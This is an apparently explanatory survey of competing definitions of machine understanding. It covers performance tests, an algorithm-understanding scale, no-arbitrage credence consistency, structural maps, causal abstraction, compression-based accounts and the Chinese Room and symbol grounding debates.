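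Leyton-Brown and Shoham would also let people add to the list of ridiculous answers after a test, so that developers can't train their systems to avoid a known list. This is reasonable if the judges apply a standard they already held. If they change the standard in response to a particular system's answers, the proof no longer supports the result, and a sceptic can keep calling more answers ridiculous.

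Leyton-Brown and Shoham "take the scope" of the questions "as given". Sato tested every problem up to a given size instead of sampling, and his results show how much the choice of scope matters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters both multiplied every pair of numbers up to 22 correctly. On all pairs up to 99, the smaller model got 6.8% wrong and the larger 1.4%. GPT-5.2 correctly said whether the number of 1s was odd or even in every string of up to four 0s and 1s, but it got the string 11000 wrong. There are 62 strings of up to five digits, so if they are equally likely and a wrong answer scores 0, that one error makes the error rate at least 1.6%, about thirty times the ceiling. By the definition, GPT-5.2 understood this task for strings of up to four digits but not for strings of up to five.

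Changing Δ_Q without changing the questions can have the same effect. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Anthropic's claude-fable-5 counted lists of up to about 317 items exactly, apart from a few errors, and began to fail at slightly greater lengths. Its average score would be high on a test of mostly short lists and low on a test of mostly 500-item lists.

To avoid having to choose a range, Sato proposes reporting the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes. This works for multiplication, but there is no obvious way to order questions about Buddhism by size. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could reply that verdicts should depend on the scope. That seems right, but then anyone who reports a verdict has to publish the distribution along with the score.

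A large enough table also passes. If Q is finite, a table of correct answers to every question has a perfect score. A finite table can also pass when Q is an infinite list of questions, because any probability distribution over the list puts all but a tiny part of its weight on finitely many of them. A table covering all but 0.00052 of the weight would pass even if every other answer were ridiculous. If "I don't know" scores above 0, a table with correct answers to 70% of the questions, by weight, can give that answer to the rest and still pass. A table also counts as an explanation, since Leyton-Brown and Shoham's examples of acceptable procedures include "a precise table being looked up".

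Anyone who thinks that a lookup table such as Ned Block's conversational machine understands nothing has to reject a definition by performance. Defenders of the definition can reply that nobody could build such a table for any subject of interest, and for broad subjects they are surely right, but this only makes the counterexample impractical.

### The verdict of 2024, and what has happened since

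Shoham presented these ideas in a seminar in May 2023. The announcement, Stanford HAI's *Yoav Shoham* (2023), summarised his view that language models "as currently built" are necessary but not sufficient for understanding. In the paper, which followed in June 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that models pass in very narrow scopes, such as naming the capitals of countries, but conclude that they "can't be said to understand nontrivial domains".

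They based this verdict on the ChatGPT session about events A, B and C, which they say was not an isolated case, and on a general description of models as unreliable, occasionally ridiculous, opaque and unable to explain themselves. They did not run their own test, and opacity isn't part of the definition. The verdict may well have been right for the models of the time. Even after removing the faulty questions from their simple benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found that none of the leading models of January 2025 got everything right on most of them. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", where "it" is the coffee.

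Nobody appears to have published a run of the full criterion on models from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 verdict is little evidence about current ones. The closest measurement is in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimated how often models fail on variations of school-level maths problems that they nearly always solve. On one template, the failure rates were 0.025% for a small open model from OpenAI, 0.033% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. If every failure counted as ridiculous, the first two models would be below the ceiling of 0.00052 (0.052%) and the third would be above it. These results cover a single type of question, far narrower than the subjects of the 2024 verdict, but they show that people can measure rates this low and that some models now achieve them on easy material.

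### Levels of understanding an algorithm

Reid and Vempala propose a scale for understanding algorithms, which captures degrees of understanding that a pass-or-fail verdict ignores. They also define understanding by what it enables a system to do. Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the pair with the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. Starting with 24 and 15, it gets 15 and 9, then 9 and 6, then 6 and 3. Dividing 6 by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, so the GCD is 3.

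| Level | What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get the right output for simple inputs | Find GCD(24, 15) |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Give the steps for a particular input | Find GCD(462, 948), showing each step |
| 3. Representation | Give instructions that work for every input | Write a program for the GCD of any two integers |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a given audience | Find the x below 55 for which GCD(55, x) takes the most steps |
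| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out what happens when the algorithm or its input changes | Decide whether GCD(2x, y) always takes more divisions than GCD(x, y) when x > y |

The answer to the Level 4 example is 34, because 34 and 55 are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, and such pairs make the algorithm take the most divisions. The Level 5 claim is false, because GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions and GCD(6, 2) takes one.

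Reid and Vempala say that a hard-coded script could reach Level 3, so only the top two levels are meant to capture what a script lacks. But the formal definitions of those levels are too demanding. At Level 5, a system must determine whether another algorithm gives the same output as the original on every input. No general procedure can do this for every algorithm, so no computer program could fully reach Level 5 as they define it. Level 1 is too lenient, because it requires correct answers on inputs below some limit of time and memory without specifying the limit. A system could therefore qualify by handling only trivial cases. In practice, the scale depends on which questions the examiner picks, much as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition does.

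To try it out, Reid and Vempala wrote one question per level about Euclid's algorithm and one per level about the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the greatest flow a network of pipes or roads can carry. They wrote three versions of each set and marked every answer from 0 to 2. Thirty-four students took part. The results cover 23, 10 doctoral students and 13 undergraduates, because Reid and Vempala excluded those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who left most of the questions blank. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each answered the same questions, plus 60 randomised sets.

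The students' average scores fell steadily from Level 1 to Level 5. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates, but clearly so only at Levels 4 and 5. These results are decent evidence that the scale tracks depth of understanding in people, though the sample is small. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-3.5 at every level. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the doctoral students, who were still clearly better at Level 5.

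Unlike the students, the models did better at Level 3, writing code, than at Level 2, carrying out the steps. Reid and Vempala suggest this is because code for well-known algorithms is common in training data. Their definition requires a system to reach Levels 1 and 2 before Level 3, so a model that writes a correct program but makes mistakes in following it has no clear place on the scale.

Answers to one question suggest that similar scores can also reflect different abilities. The question required a network in which Ford-Fulkerson would find exactly six paths. Six of the nine students who were given it drew six separate routes from start to finish, and the other three didn't try. None of the GPT models' networks needed six paths. Reid and Vempala conclude that GPT-4 has a "functional understanding" of both algorithms that is "not fully robust". They warn against concluding that it understands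 the algorithms better than undergraduates do, since the groups were small and the students may have been tired. All three models are now old, so these results don't describe current models.

### Understanding as leaving no sure profit

Both approaches need someone to decide which answers are right. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, needs no answer key because it defines understanding as consistency among a model's degrees of belief, or credences.

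Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to "Mont Blanc is higher than Mount Elbrus" and 0.5 to its negation, and that each credence is the price at which it will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A trader sells the model one ticket on each claim and collects 1.20. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.20, or 0.10 per ticket, whichever mountain is higher. Economists call a riskless profit like this arbitrage, and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

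In general, let q(φ) be the model's credence in a claim φ, and let x_φ be the number of tickets on φ that the trader buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. The trader's guaranteed profit is

g(x) = min_w Σ x_φ (w(φ) − q(φ)),

where w runs over the logically possible situations and w(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that situation and 0 if it is false. The numbers of tickets, ignoring signs, may add up to at most 1. Selling half a ticket on each claim about Mont Blanc gives g = 0.1. The model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no allowed set of bets on up to k logically related claims guarantees a profit of more than ε. For all claims taken together, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest change that would make the credences consistent. Here that means moving each of them by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4.

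The link with understanding comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that the meaning of an expression lies in the inferences it licenses. Someone who understands "not" should become less confident of a claim's negation as they become more confident of the claim. Dragonevskiy also requires a model to give the same price to the same claim in different words, formats or languages. The definition includes the limit k because checking a large set of claims for complete consistency is, as far as anyone knows, computationally intractable. Any real system, human or machine, can therefore be consistent only up to a point, which gives "degree of understanding" a definite meaning.

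Dragonevskiy first measured four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, reading their credences from the probabilities they gave to the first token of an answer. The plan was to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, and the highest median was 0.024. Dragonevskiy accepted this result and then looked for particular areas where the models were inconsistent, which is weaker evidence because the search came after the data. Betting on the same claims in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format gave an average guaranteed profit of 0.15 against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.064 against the 7-billion one. By the definition, the larger model understood "capital of", since it was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but not "higher than", since the median profit on claims about the heights of mountains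 was 0.43.

The next experiments trained the 1.5-billion model on true and false statements, with a penalty equal to the trader's best profit. On new material, the median profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the same model trained without the penalty. But in two of the four runs, the model became consistent by giving credences that no longer tracked the truth. In some cases it gave every statement a credence of 0.5, and in others it gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for credences far from the known truth. Over ten runs, the profit from negations was 0.0015 and accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 0.282 and 83.2% without either penalty. With the same settings, one run in four of the 7-billion model collapsed.

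Later runs separated the effects of the two penalties. The truth penalty alone cut the profit from negations to 0.118, so it accounts for some of that improvement. Consistency between formats improved only with the trader, from 0.116 to 0.041. The gains from training also appeared in Phi-3.5, a model from another family. It therefore looks possible to train small models to be consistent in this way, although nobody has tested this on free text or on large models.

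The most important result for the definition is Dragonevskiy's admission that the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence was close to 1 almost everywhere, on a scale from 0 (a credence of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). This was true even though the test included claims about fictional entities. A model that is certain of a claim and equally certain that its negation is false leaves the trader nothing to gain, whether or not it has any reason to be certain. Some of the model's apparent consistency was therefore what Dragonevskiy calls "confident degeneration", which the measure can't distinguish from well-founded belief.

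The definition is also easy to satisfy. A program that ignores its input and always returns 0.5 gives the trader no profit on the patterns tested, so by this definition it understands "capital of" perfectly. What Dragonevskiy calls a "coherent flat-earther", whose false beliefs are all consistent with one another, also meets the definition. Dragonevskiy concedes both points and limits the claim to the inferential part of understanding. The preprint has had no external peer review, only simulated reviews by language models. Only the project's own files record the criteria that Dragonevskiy set in advance.

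The program that always returns 0.5 would fail Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test, and so would the flat-earther if the questions were about the shape of the Earth. A system can also pass their test and fail Dragonevskiy's. Suppose it answers "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.5, and it gives 0.7 to a true claim and 0.45 to its negation. Both answers are correct, but a trader can still make a guaranteed profit of 0.075 per unit staked.

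## Definitions by internal structure

A large enough table of correct answers satisfies any definition based on answers alone. People who want to exclude the table usually look at how a system arrives at its answers. On their view, a system understands a target if it contains something with the same structure as the target and uses it to produce its answers. The definition requires both because a system could contain an accurate model and not use it, just as a tourist could leave an accurate map of the Paris metro in a suitcase and get lost.

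### Models that match their targets

Freeborn gives one of the more careful versions of this idea. A system S understands a property p of a target T to the extent that it meets four criteria:

- S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
- M tracks p without memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of M to those of T.
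- S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

In a network that predicts moves in a board game, the bridge principles include the code that turns moves into tokens and the rule that takes the highest-scoring output as the prediction. Freeborn counts such links as part of the system only if the system's makers fixed them in advance and they run automatically. Otherwise a researcher could supply the understanding by interpreting the outputs cleverly afterwards. To check for memorising, Freeborn would change features that shouldn't matter to p, such as the background of a photograph, and see whether the predictions hold.

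"Tracks" can mean several things, and Freeborn concentrates on structure. M tracks p structurally if there is a structural map, a mapping h between target and model that preserves the relations relevant to p. Freeborn's example is a physics student predicting how many nuclei remain in a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive form of barium. About half of any sample decays every two and a half minutes. The student writes

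dN/dt = −λN,

which means that the number of nuclei, N, falls at a rate proportional to how many are left. Let h take each state of the sample to a number on the student's page, the expected count of nuclei, and let W stand for waiting two and a half minutes. Then for every state s of the sample,

h(W(s)) = ½ h(s).

If a sample starts with 1,000,000 radioactive nuclei, counting those left after one half-life gives about 500,000, and so does halving the initial count on paper. The match is approximate because individual nuclei decay at random.

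Freeborn also trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The network trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of those right while failing on the rest, and only after much more training did it succeed on the rest too. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier examined the inside of a similar network and found that it added by combining rotations. In simplified form, h takes each number a to a turn of a × 360/113 degrees, and

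h(a + b mod 113) = h(a) followed by h(b).

For 110 and 5, the turns are about 350.4 and 15.9 degrees. They add up to 366.4 degrees, which is a full circle plus 6.4 degrees, the position for 2.

Freeborn's own evidence for this structure is that the network's scores for the possible answers depend mainly on a + b. That would also be true of a complete table of correct answers, so it doesn't show that the network uses rotations. The evidence for rotations comes from Nanda and colleagues' work, while the network's answers for pairs it never saw are the evidence against memorising.

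Experiments with Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs, give more direct evidence that a model uses information in its internal state. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the position of the discs from the model's internal state. The best probes got about 98% of squares right, while probes of an untrained model did much worse. This shows that the internal state contains the position, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers altered the internal state until the probe gave a different position, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position, even when no legal game could have reached it.

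Freeborn concludes that the modular addition and Othello networks understand their targets. According to Freeborn's more general "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", deep learning networks often acquire real understanding, but it tends to be a patchwork of regularities that each hold in some region, stored in variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject. Freeborn argues that a large network can represent both patchworks and unified rules, but training tends to reach a patchwork first, and once errors are rare there is little pressure to reorganise. The modular addition network moved beyond a patchwork partly because its training penalised large parameters, which favours simpler solutions. A 2025 study cited by Freeborn found that language models do arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb rather than memorised sums or a general rule.

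The hypothesis seems plausible, but Freeborn's examples do little to establish it. They are small networks with exactly known targets, and one example suggests how much the designer can contribute. Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's records of Mars. One fitted the planet's position in the sky directly to the date. It captured regularities such as the backward loops that Mars appears to make, but did not by itself give the shape of the orbit. The other had the assumption that planets move in ellipses built into it, and it estimated the eccentricity of Mars's orbit at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn grants that it's debatable how much of this understanding belongs to the network. The paper doesn't cover large language models, because it would first have to be established whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding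 of the world.

### Four tests for a model of the world

*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) also defines understanding in terms of internal models. It treats a phenomenon as a set of elements together with their relations to each other and to other things. A system understands the phenomenon better when its models cover more of these elements and represent them more accurately. For example, someone could understand how a car engine works but not how cars fit into city traffic, or the reverse.

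They propose four tests, each scored from 0 to 1. Bread dough makes a convenient example.

- **Predict.** A baker who has noticed that dough rises faster in July than in January can predict how long it will take. Correlations are enough for this, so Thórisson and colleagues regard prediction as the crudest evidence.
- **Achieve goals.** To make dough rise faster in January, the baker needs to know that warmth matters and the month doesn't. This takes some knowledge of causes. Producing an effective plan is enough, since carrying it out may depend on unrelated skills.
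- **Explain.** A baker could put the dough near the oven out of habit, without knowing why it helps. An explanation would mention that yeast gives off gas faster when warm and that the dough traps the gas.
- **Re-create.** The baker produces a model of rising dough detailed enough to reproduce its essential features.

Thórisson and colleagues hold that the quality of a system's models is what makes it understand. Success on these four tests is only evidence of that, though they think a proper assessment needs all four. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, by contrast, hold that understanding is nothing more than performance.

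The whole definition depends on accuracy, but accuracy is defined only informally. Thórisson and colleagues say that models are more accurate the "closer" they come to representing the parts of a phenomenon, but they give no measure of closeness, and there are many ways to divide rising dough into parts. They also describe a system, built on the theory, that learned to take part in spoken interviews by observing people. They regard this as strong evidence for the theory. It is decent evidence that the design works, but people who define understanding differently could accept the same result.

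### Finding the algorithm inside a network

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed causal abstraction, a method that gives a more exact meaning to the claim that a network contains a structure and uses it. The method compares the network with an algorithm that people can read. For example, it can test whether a network that adds three numbers does so by computing (a + b) + c.

1. Write the algorithm with a name for its intermediate result: S = a + b, and then output = S + c.
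2. Propose an alignment, a claim about which part of the network holds each variable. Here the claim is that one neuron, H, holds S.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, the ordinary outputs are 6 and 16.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, but give S the value it has for the source. S becomes 9, c is still 3, and the output is 12.
5. Do the same to the network. Run it on the source and record H, then run it on the base, overwrite H with the recorded value and let the later layers finish.

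Steps 4 and 5 are called an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines this as the output for the base input when chosen variables are set to the values they take for the source input. If the network returns 12, its output matches the algorithm's. If H holds b + c instead, its recorded value is 5 + 7 = 12, and the network returns 1 + 12 = 13. If H holds a + b but the later layers ignore it, the network still returns 6. A probe that only reads H could not detect this last case, because it would find a + b whether or not the later layers used it.

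A single match could be luck, especially if the output can only be true or false. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Networks often spread a value over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds p = S + c and another holds q = S − c. Neither neuron holds S, but a researcher can recover it as (p + q)/2, and c as (p − q)/2. For the base input, p = 6 and q = 0, so S = 3 and c = 3. Replacing S with 9, keeping c at 3, and converting back gives p = 12 and q = 6. If the network's output is p, it returns 12, which is correct for S = 9 and c = 3. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) covers such cases. The conversion from neurons to variables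 is called an alignment map, and this one is linear because it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds.

A perfect score would show that the network implements the algorithm, but not that it understands arithmetic. A network that implements a bad rule of thumb could also score 100% when compared with that rule. We can use causal abstraction to find out what the "something inside" is and whether the network uses it, but we still have to argue that this algorithm has the structure that understanding the target requires.

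### Maps that come too cheaply

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, but not what the parts or relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that someone who knew only this structure would know almost nothing except how many things there are.

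To see why, suppose Ann is older than Bea and Bea is older than Cal. Now take a spoon, a lake and a song. Define a relation R that holds between the spoon and the lake, the lake and the song, and the spoon and the song, and nowhere else. If we match Ann with the spoon, Bea with the lake and Cal with the song, R has exactly the structure of "older than". We could have done this with any three things. So to say that some relation among them has this structure is to say only that there are three of them. (Hilary Putnam later made a related argument about what words refer to.)

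The same trick works on an untrained network. Suppose we record its internal state for each number from 0 to 112. If these states all differ, we can define the "sum" of any two states as the state for the sum of their numbers modulo 113, so the states for 110 and 5 add to the state for 2. The map from numbers to states then preserves addition modulo 113, even though the network can't add. A definition that requires only that such a map exist is therefore far too weak.

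The natural reply is to require that the system itself compute the relation. Later layers of the modular addition network combine the rotations, whereas no part of the untrained network computes our made-up sums. Freeborn's restrictions on bridge principles have a similar purpose. Causal abstraction looks even safer, because the researcher changes the internal state and observes what the network does.

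Causal abstraction has a version of the same problem. Suppose a layer of the adding network carries a, b and c in three separate neurons. A researcher can choose an alignment map that converts these into S = a + b, a and c. The base input (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 1, 3). Replacing S with 9 gives (9, 1, 3), and converting back gives a = 1, b = 8, c = 3. The later layers add these up and return 12, which matches the output of the algorithm (a + b) + c when a + b is set to 9.

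But this result doesn't depend on the order in which the later layers add. The researcher could also have tested the rival algorithm a + (b + c), with an alignment map that converts the neurons into T = b + c, a and c. T is 12 for the source, and putting that value into the base gives a = 1, b = 9 and c = 3. The network then returns 13, as the rival algorithm predicts. Both algorithms score 100% on every pair of inputs because the alignment map itself does the first addition.

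Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if there are no limits on how complex an alignment map can be, some map will perfectly fit any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs produce different internal states, so a map can recover everything about the input from the state. Another is, roughly, that every possible output is reachable from some internal state, so there is always a state the map can use to produce the output the algorithm requires. Without limits on the map, a perfect fit therefore shows that the network's outputs match the algorithm's, but gives no evidence about how the network computes them.

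Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Sutter and colleagues took models with random parameters, which can't do the task, and found alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also got perfect or near-perfect fits for small trained models that couldn't do it. In another task, a network has to judge whether pairs of objects match. Earlier researchers had found that the network's first layer was the easiest to align with the algorithms they tested, but this difference between layers disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful maps.

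### Which maps to allow

Most researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their general result doesn't apply to these. The restriction doesn't fully solve the problem, because addition is a linear operation and the maps that fitted both orders of addition were linear. It helps most when the algorithm's intermediate steps are harder, such as checking whether two words are the same, because a linear map can't compute those steps itself.

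Restricting the maps to linear ones also needs a justification, because the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks store information in a form that linear maps can extract. The Othello model provides some evidence for this. Early probes of the board had to be non-linear, but Nanda later found that linear probes worked well if they classified each disc as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. However, Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks encode some concepts non-linearly. They also point out that a network computes non-linear functions, so there is no obvious reason why everything inside it should be linear.

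A better justification might come from how networks compute. Each layer starts with a linear calculation, which can pick out a linearly encoded quantity. If a researcher can find S with a linear map, the next layer could easily have used it. If finding S takes a large non-linear map, the map may be computing S instead of the network. A successful test with linear maps is therefore fairly informative, provided the algorithm's steps aren't linear themselves. A failed test is less informative, because the network could use several layers to decode something that no linear map can find.

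Researchers can also run controls by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network of the same design. If the scores are just as high, they come from the map rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers can also report how complex a map has to be. In experiments with the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for a perfect fit fell as training went on, as we'd expect if training gradually built the algorithm into the model. However, they see no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Someone could try to settle this by penalizing every bit needed to describe the map, but that requires a theory of how long descriptions have to be.

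### Understanding as compression

Some people define understanding itself in terms of short descriptions. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) describes a fellow student who memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to falsehoods. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. A logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general strategy, and can work out the rest. Wilkenfeld thinks understanding consists in this ability, so that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

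This definition is comparative, so it has no pass mark, and what counts as useful depends on the context. To make "smaller" precise, Wilkenfeld uses a version of minimum description length, a principle from statistics. For data D and a hypothesis H, the total is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number of bits it takes to state whatever the hypothesis leaves out. For a long string that alternates between 0 and 1, the rule is short and leaves almost nothing out. For random digits, no rule is likely to help, and the total is about as long as the data.

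One problem is that compressing data isn't the same as understanding where it came from. Wilkenfeld considers 22 scattered points that roughly follow a simple curve. A degree-ten polynomial might describe those points more briefly than the simple curve and a list of its errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the polynomial would then be better for understanding these points alone, although the simple curve would give a better understanding of the wider world, including future data.

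The account is also difficult to apply to machines, because a computer could compress a proof just by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, as a program does when it zips a novel. Wilkenfeld replies that the account is about persons, who would hardly ever compress a proof that way. That may be a good defence for people, but a network might well compress a proof that way. Freeborn therefore treats compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them has compressed its training images, but it will fail on a cow at the beach. Freeborn requires the compression to capture regularities that persist when irrelevant features change.

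### What nobody can certify

Minimum description length needs a code for hypotheses and data, and different codes give different lengths. Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter used to weight their environments, is an attempt at a more neutral measure. For a string x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Choosing another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

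Showing that a string is compressible is easy. The program "print 01 500,000 times" outputs a string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1, and anyone can run it and check. The program's length, perhaps a few hundred bits, is an upper bound on K(x).

It's much harder to show that no shorter program exists. Running all the shorter programs won't always settle it, because some may never stop, and there is no general way to tell which programs will eventually stop. The same problem made Legg and Hutter's formula uncomputable.

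No cleverer method always works either. Suppose a procedure could determine, for any string and any number, whether the string's complexity is greater than that number. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, uses the procedure to find the first one whose complexity is greater than 1,000,000, prints it and stops. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. Our program consists of the procedure and a few extra lines, say 50,000 bits in total. This 50,000-bit program would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the procedure itself were longer than a million bits, we could use a larger number, which takes only a few more bits to write down. So no such procedure exists. A procedure that never gave a wrong answer but sometimes gave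 none could exist, but by the same argument it could never certify a complexity much greater than its own length.

This makes a compression-based test one-sided. A short description of a system's behaviour shows that the behaviour follows a pattern, but a tester who can't find one may have missed it, so the failure doesn't prove that the system has merely memorised its answers. Testers also can't certify in general that a system has found the simplest account of its subject. They can avoid the problem by allowing only certain kinds of description, such as polynomials, but then the result depends on which kinds they allow, much as causal abstraction depends on the choice of maps.

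Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, reach a similar limit with a different definition. Their learner outputs a program after each new example as its current guess at the concept. It understands the concept if, from some point on, it always outputs the same correct program. After seeing ten even numbers, a learner might settle on "divisible by 2", or settle for a while on "divisible by 2 and less than a billion", which fits the same ten. Achille and Soatto conclude that an outside observer can't, in general, know in finite time that a learner has understood.

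Even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable, it would not distinguish a table from a rule. The full table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits to write out, but its Kolmogorov complexity is far lower, because a very short program can print it. By that measure, the table is about as compressed as the rule for addition. If we instead measured the space a system actually takes up, a network of the design that Freeborn used would count as understanding addition less well than the table does. Such a network has more than 400,000 parameters, which even at one bit each would take up over four times as much space as the table.

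To get the intended verdict, we have to measure a description of how the network computes its answers, such as the one in terms of rotations. To do that, we must decide which descriptions of its internal states are legitimate, which again raises the question of which maps to allow.

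## Why some hold that no formal property is enough

Each definition so far relies on a formal property of a system, such as its average score, the structure of its calculations or the length of its shortest description. Some philosophers think no definition of this kind can work, because a system could have any formal property and still understand nothing.

### The person in the room

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument for this view. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which look to him like meaningless squiggles, and rules in English for matching some squiggles with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out replies that a native speaker could have written. The argument goes roughly like this:

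1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape, whatever they mean.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow the rules of any program that answers questions in Chinese.
3. That person still wouldn't understand Chinese.
4. If running a program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.
5. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

The argument applies to language models as well as rulebooks. Computing f_θ takes only simple arithmetic, so a person with enough paper could do it by hand. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions per token, which would take about 440 years at one a second. The person would still satisfy any formal definition that the model satisfies. If the definition requires a structural map, the numbers on the paper have the same structure as the numbers in the computer.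 If it requires that replacing an intermediate value changes the answer in the right way, the person can erase that number, write in another and continue.

Searle accepted that some machines can understand, because he thought brains are machines that produce understanding through their causal powers. A simulation lacks those powers, in his view, much as a simulated storm doesn't make people wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. So even if Searle is right, a formal property could be necessary for understanding, or good evidence of it.

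### The whole system, and the robot

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. In Searle's main answer, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. Searle argues that the whole system is then inside the man, who still doesn't understand Chinese.

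This answer assumes that if anything in the man's head understands Chinese, he does. But a Mac can run a simulated Windows computer, which can open programs that the Mac's own system can't, even though the simulation is entirely inside the Mac. In the same way, the man might be running a second mind. If we asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, while the answer to the same question in Chinese would be yes. Searle found this absurd. I don't think we can rely much on intuition here, since nobody has met a person who has memorised 7 billion numbers. The systems reply gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise, but no reason to think that the system understands.

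The robot reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection to things in the world. Searle answers by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move an arm, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Searle adds that those who make this reply concede his main point, that running the program isn't enough for understanding. That seems right, since they think the robot understands but the same program in a room would not.

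Searle later reduced the argument to the premise that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, their meaning. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this an empirical claim that may be true or false. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990 with a parody. Suppose someone rejects the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves because waving a magnet in a dark room doesn't light up the room. The magnet does produce waves, but they are far too weak and too low in frequency to see. Likewise, we might fail to see understanding in a man shuffling symbols even if the right program is enough to produce it.

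### Words defined by other words

In 1990, Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning. He compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters.

Dictionaries are useful to people because they already know some of the words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the definition "a striped horse." Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls this indirect grounding, and thinks it depends on direct grounding through the senses and action. Words like "if" don't need grounding, because formal rules can describe their use, but he estimates that at least 95% of the words in a vocabulary refer to something, as "cat" does.

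Harnad accepts the Chinese Room argument against systems that handle only text, but not against robots. Searle can take the place of a chatbot because the same program can run on anything, including a person. He can't take the place of a robot because sensing and moving are physical processes, not just programs. Harnad therefore thinks a proper test would require a machine to match what people can do in the world as well as what they can say.

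Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and impersonates one of them. It can imitate small talk convincingly, but fails when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear. This argument seems weak to me when applied to current models, which were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had seen only two people's messages. The octopus might fail because it has seen too little text, which wouldn't show that text alone is insufficient.

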